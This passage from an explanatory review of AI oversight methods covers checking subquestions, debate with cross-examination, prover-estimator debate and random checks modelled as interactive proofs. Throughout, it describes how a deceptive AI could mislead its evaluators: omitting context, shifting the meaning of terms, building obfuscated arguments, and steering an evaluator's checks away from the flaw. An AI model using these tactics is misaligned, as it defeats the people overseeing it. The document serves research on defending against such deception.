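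An assistant that answers subquestions separately can still mislead through its choice of subquestions. If GPT-4 had been trying to get its Lojban translation accepted, it could have left *krixa* off the list and added questions about the opening words, whose answers would all check out. Questions can also contain false assumptions. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then asked most of them 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot.

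People who answered these questions in a plain survey, with no replies, later had false memories on 21.6% of the five points, compared with 10.8% for people who skipped the questions. When a chatbot asked the same questions from a script, the figure was 26.8%, which was not significantly different from the survey. When a chatbot also praised and elaborated on people's answers, the figure rose to 36.4%. In this experiment, then, the wording of the questions misled people by itself, and agreeable replies misled them further. An evaluator working through a list of subquestions could adopt a false assumption in much the same way, although judging an answer isn't the same as remembering a video.

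True claims chosen to mislead are harder to catch than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When it argued in favour, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. In a further experiment, they told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, partly because the model now failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect, mostly by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

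These were conversations, but the tactic works at least as well with separate answers. If each evaluator checks one claim and every claim is true, they will all approve, but the conclusion can still be false. The evaluators may have no reason to ask about the missing context.

A model can leave things out without intending to mislead, as happened in the subtasks about gardening, but deliberate omissions would presumably do more damage.

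### Warnings, limits and corrections

A mild warning doesn't seem to be enough. Liu and colleagues told quiz-takers that their partner might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", and Jones and colleagues told students that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. Both groups still followed a lot of bad advice. More explicit warnings may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before a persuasive chat gave some protection, and one of its experiments added a version that also disclosed the model's motives. A company that suspects its assistant of misleading evaluators can give them the general warning but won't know which motives to disclose.

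Students in Jones's first experiment, who received feedback, recognised that the unhelpful assistant was often wrong but couldn't tell why. They rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9 as explanations, on a seven-point scale. Evaluators' complaints could therefore alert a company that an assistant is unreliable without revealing that it is deceptive.

Limits on the assistant are easier to enforce. Capping the length and speed of replies would reduce the number of claims to what an evaluator might be able to check, but it would also slow down help from an honest assistant. Telling the model to be truthful works only if it complies. When Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, while the other three did so in 88% to 97%.

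Corrections had the largest effect. After the conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory, a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first two experiments, this lowered belief by 19.2 and 15.4 points, leaving people less convinced than when they started. But the correcting model had a great advantage because the researchers knew which conversations were misleading and told participants so. An evaluator facing an unknown assistant would need a second source that could find the false claims without being told where to look.

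## Questioning a copy that has not seen the conversation

Participants in the 2022 chat experiment used the reset button to follow up on a reply without letting the assistant see what it had said before. Researchers at OpenAI had developed a more formal version of this in 2019, because honest debaters kept failing to make dishonest ones commit to a definite position. In their version, the exchange continues, but certain questions go to a copy of the model that has not seen all of it.

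### Shifting definitions

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people about tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could talk to the debaters did not reliably pick the right answer. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own.

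The researchers then gave the debates more structure. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, the opponent raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one of those objections. The rounds continued until the dispute was small enough for the judge to decide.

With only 250 characters per argument, however, debaters couldn't define their terms exactly, and dishonest ones took advantage of this. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. Both steps are true only if "the iceberg" means something different in each. The ice alone does push aside more water than before, but nothing spills, because the air no longer pushes any aside. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, more displacement would make the water spill over, but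 the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the dishonest debater could adopt the meaning that made it true. The opponent could try to explain the trick, but this was hard in so few characters and didn't work reliably.

### Asking an earlier copy

Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. If the debaters are AI models, the organisers can save a copy of a model whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters and show the judge the reply. The copy has access to the argument it just made but was saved before the opponent attacked a particular step, so it can't choose its definition to avoid that attack.

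In the iceberg debate, the opponent would ask whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or includes the air. If the answer is the ice alone, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it includes the air, the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the copy gives different answers when asked repeatedly, or refuses to answer, the opponent can show this to the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge only has to read the replies that matter.

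After a chat is reset, the model can't explain what it meant by a word in its earlier argument and can only give a new interpretation of it. But a saved copy still has the whole argument up to the point where it was saved.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues needed substitutes. In one, the debaters go back to the disputed statement, settle what it meant and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In another, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement answers the question, but the researchers had not tested this. They report that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" but give no accuracy figures. Their debates are therefore only weak evidence that cross-examination solves the problem of shifting definitions, though they are good evidence that the problem exists.

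They also give a mathematical argument, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, debate without cross-examination can settle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

One of the rules could hurt honest debaters because it lets the opponent ask the copy the same question about ten times and show the judge only the most useful reply. If a model gives a stray answer 10% of the time, the chance of at least one stray answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A judge who treats every contradiction as proof of dishonesty would then often punish an honest model. A reader who commented on the proposal raised a similar problem, which is that a question can be so obscure that two honest people would answer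 it differently. Showing the judge how often each answer came up would be fairer than showing a single one.

Separate contexts can also make a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a model split questions into subquestions, answer each in a separate context and combine the results. The model kept only some of the accuracy it gained from reasoning in one continuous text. But its final answer depended more on its written reasoning, and changed more often when the researchers cut that reasoning short or inserted a mistake. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is an early sign that isolation can make reasoning easier to check, with some loss of accuracy.

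### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination can expose something a debater knows and is hiding, but not a mistake that even the debater can't find. Barnes ran into this problem when she argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one jet goes further. She was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the flaw.

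In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument for it is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its prime factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to do much of the work of factoring the number to find out which. If she guesses, her opponent can split the range she picked in two and make the same claims about each half.

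Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. They were more worried about their physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for each one, and nothing obvious would distinguish it from an honest argument.

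Their example from formal logic shows how to construct one. Suppose a debater has to defend a false conclusion *F*. She picks a claim *A* that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the second assertion is false, because a true claim can't imply a false one. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, because in logic a false claim implies anything. She then supports each assertion with two more in the same way, using new claims whose truth she doesn't know. After two rounds she has four assertions, and after ten she has 1,024. Only one is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true, yet together they imply *F*.

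In a debate, the honest debater has to direct the judge to the false step. If she can only guess which of 1,024 steps is false, she will almost always pick a true one and lose. Stepwise checking fails in a similar way. Each evaluator gets a single assertion, finds it very likely and sensibly accepts it, but the conclusion is false.

Demanding near-certainty at every step would not solve this, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. The two sides' probabilities for the most detailed claims differed by at most about four percentage points (nearly 100% versus 96%). To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics.

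Iterated amplification has the same weakness if somebody splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. In a reply to a reader, Barnes explains that nobody can always tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions. Fresh copies of the model don't help, because they can't locate the flaw either. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw by searching, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

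### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw. It has two AI players, a prover and an estimator:

1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument for its answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true.
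3. The prover picks a subclaim and claims that the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. It then splits this subclaim further.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the small claim that remains. The prover supplies the evidence for it without seeing any of the debate.

The prover earns points by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors. Before the last round, the scoring compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the claim's parts. The prover can therefore score when the estimator contradicts itself.

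Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator rejects the claim as a whole and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is only ten percentage points too low, so the prover gains little. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most one percentage point. The estimator therefore does well by stating its uncertainty accurately.

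Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that correct answers score highest under certain assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument, and the players must have similar abilities, although the estimator may need somewhat more computing power. Each round must also involve only a few subclaims, because the proven upper bound on the computing power the estimator needs grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The guarantee applies on average, so the judge may still be wrong about individual questions.

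The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most *ρ* × ε, where *ρ* should be small. Suppose that eight of 12 studies found a drug effective. If two of those eight were wrong, the majority would disappear, so an error rate of a quarter could overturn the conclusion, and *ρ* is 4. In a proof where all 12 steps must be right, one error could overturn the conclusion, so *ρ* is 12.

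How much the method helps depends on *ρ*. With *q* subclaims per round and *d* rounds, an opponent who guesses where to look needs roughly *q*^*d* debates to catch one flaw. In prover-estimator debate, training gets a useful signal after on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates. With ten subclaims and three rounds, guessing takes about 1,000 debates. Prover-estimator debate takes about eight if *ρ* is 2, but it also takes about 1,000 if every step has to be right, because *ρ* is then 10.

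When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the estimator can defeat them, so the method rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting wrong ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and this kind of debate for less exact ones. Their main theorem originally relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three new co-authors corrected in a July 2026 revision. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues this work by studying stability as a form of fractional block sensitivity, an existing mathematical measure of how easily a yes-or-no result flips when groups of inputs change.

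Barnes replied to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post about the method. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it solved the examples that she and Christiano had described. She argued that it had always been possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was accepting the honest ones among them. Requiring stability excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs every step. But she also thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable.

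In the same discussion, Irving agreed that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against. He also accepted that a consistent human bias, such as a tendency to believe pleasant claims, could undermine the result. A company would therefore need evidence about both its models and its judges before relying on the theorem.

The first attempt to train models with this method did not work. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, questions about the QuALITY stories, and stronger models in place of the human judge. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%.

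Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the method's incentives and the way models learn, not to the models' size. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models may have been too weak to split a question sensibly. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, so the failure is a reason to worry about training but doesn't test the theory.

### Random checks within a conversation

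Prover-estimator debate trains models, but an evaluator often has one model and a finished answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this situation using interactive proofs, a concept from computer science. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful but untrusted prover, and chooses the questions so that a false claim is likely to fail at least one of them.

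In the main example, a conference organiser has to decide whether an AI-written schedule is free of conflicts. She might ask whether a speaker, Lee, can attend both his assigned sessions, then compare the times with her records. If his keynote ends at 10:30 and his panel starts at 10:15, she can reject the schedule at once. Accepting it is harder because she has to know how much evidence a passed check provides.

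This depends on two limits for each round. The false-pass bound, *q*, is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly. The execution bound, *c*, is the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every check that she gets wrong ends in a pass, so a false claim passes with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *q*).

Her evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest probability she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the evidence has to reach 20. She rejects the claim if any check fails.

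More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, either because she makes a mistake or because the model gives an inadequate reply. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 matrices (tables of numbers). The evaluator picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the two original matrices in turn and then by the model's product, and compares the results. A wrong product fails at least half of the time, so *q* is 0.5. The researchers assume that the model replies adequately 99% of the time and that the evaluator divides a fixed amount of effort among the checks. With up to five checks, this lets her carry out each one correctly about 99% of the time. Their formulas give these limits:

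| Number of checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 86.6% |

She must use exactly five checks to guarantee that she accepts at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact test, but the researchers assume she would do this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of false claims could pass. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet both targets. The example therefore shows that small checks can be better, but not that they are better for real people.

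Random checks are much less useful when each covers only a small part of the answer. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one of them, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. Even if the organiser carries out 90% of her checks correctly, she needs 332 passes in a row to reach the 5% target. It would be easier to check all 100 requirements once.

The calculation also requires *q* and *c* to hold in every round, after any possible conversation, and not just on average, because the model's replies can influence what the evaluator asks next. Suppose each check should expose an error half the time, so that a false claim seems to have a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks. If the model's first reply leads her to use the other four checks on correct parts of the answer, those checks can't expose the error, and the real chance is 1 in 2. A misleading assistant could do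 this by drawing her attention to a harmless oddity elsewhere in the schedule. It could also lower *c* by giving accurate replies in a form that is hard to compare with the records.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to make some questions independent of the conversation. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement. In each round, she draws one at random with a fixed probability, say one in five, and otherwise follows up on whatever looks suspicious. The model receives only the question, with no indication of whether she drew it at random. This method keeps the conversation from influencing some of the questions, whereas cross-examination keeps it out of the answering model's memory. But follow-up questions don't count towards the guarantee, so the method can take many more passes. For the 100-requirement schedule, the number needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

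The researchers have not tested the method with people, but they have simulated free questioning between models, without the random checks or the evidence rule. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 questioned the more capable Sonnet 4.6 about the advanced science questions in GPQA Diamond. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct initial answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6% of the time, and 9% of the time when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted a larger share of the wrong initial answers (32%) than of the right ones (25%). Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the claims that mattered, in which case questioning could do little to help it.

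Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that randomly assigns human evaluators to three groups with the same claims, tools and total time. One group would check the whole answer at once, another would do separate checks with the evidence already laid out, and the third would do the same separate checks but ask the model for evidence as needed. Comparing the last two groups would show whether asking for evidence adds anything once evaluators have good subquestions.
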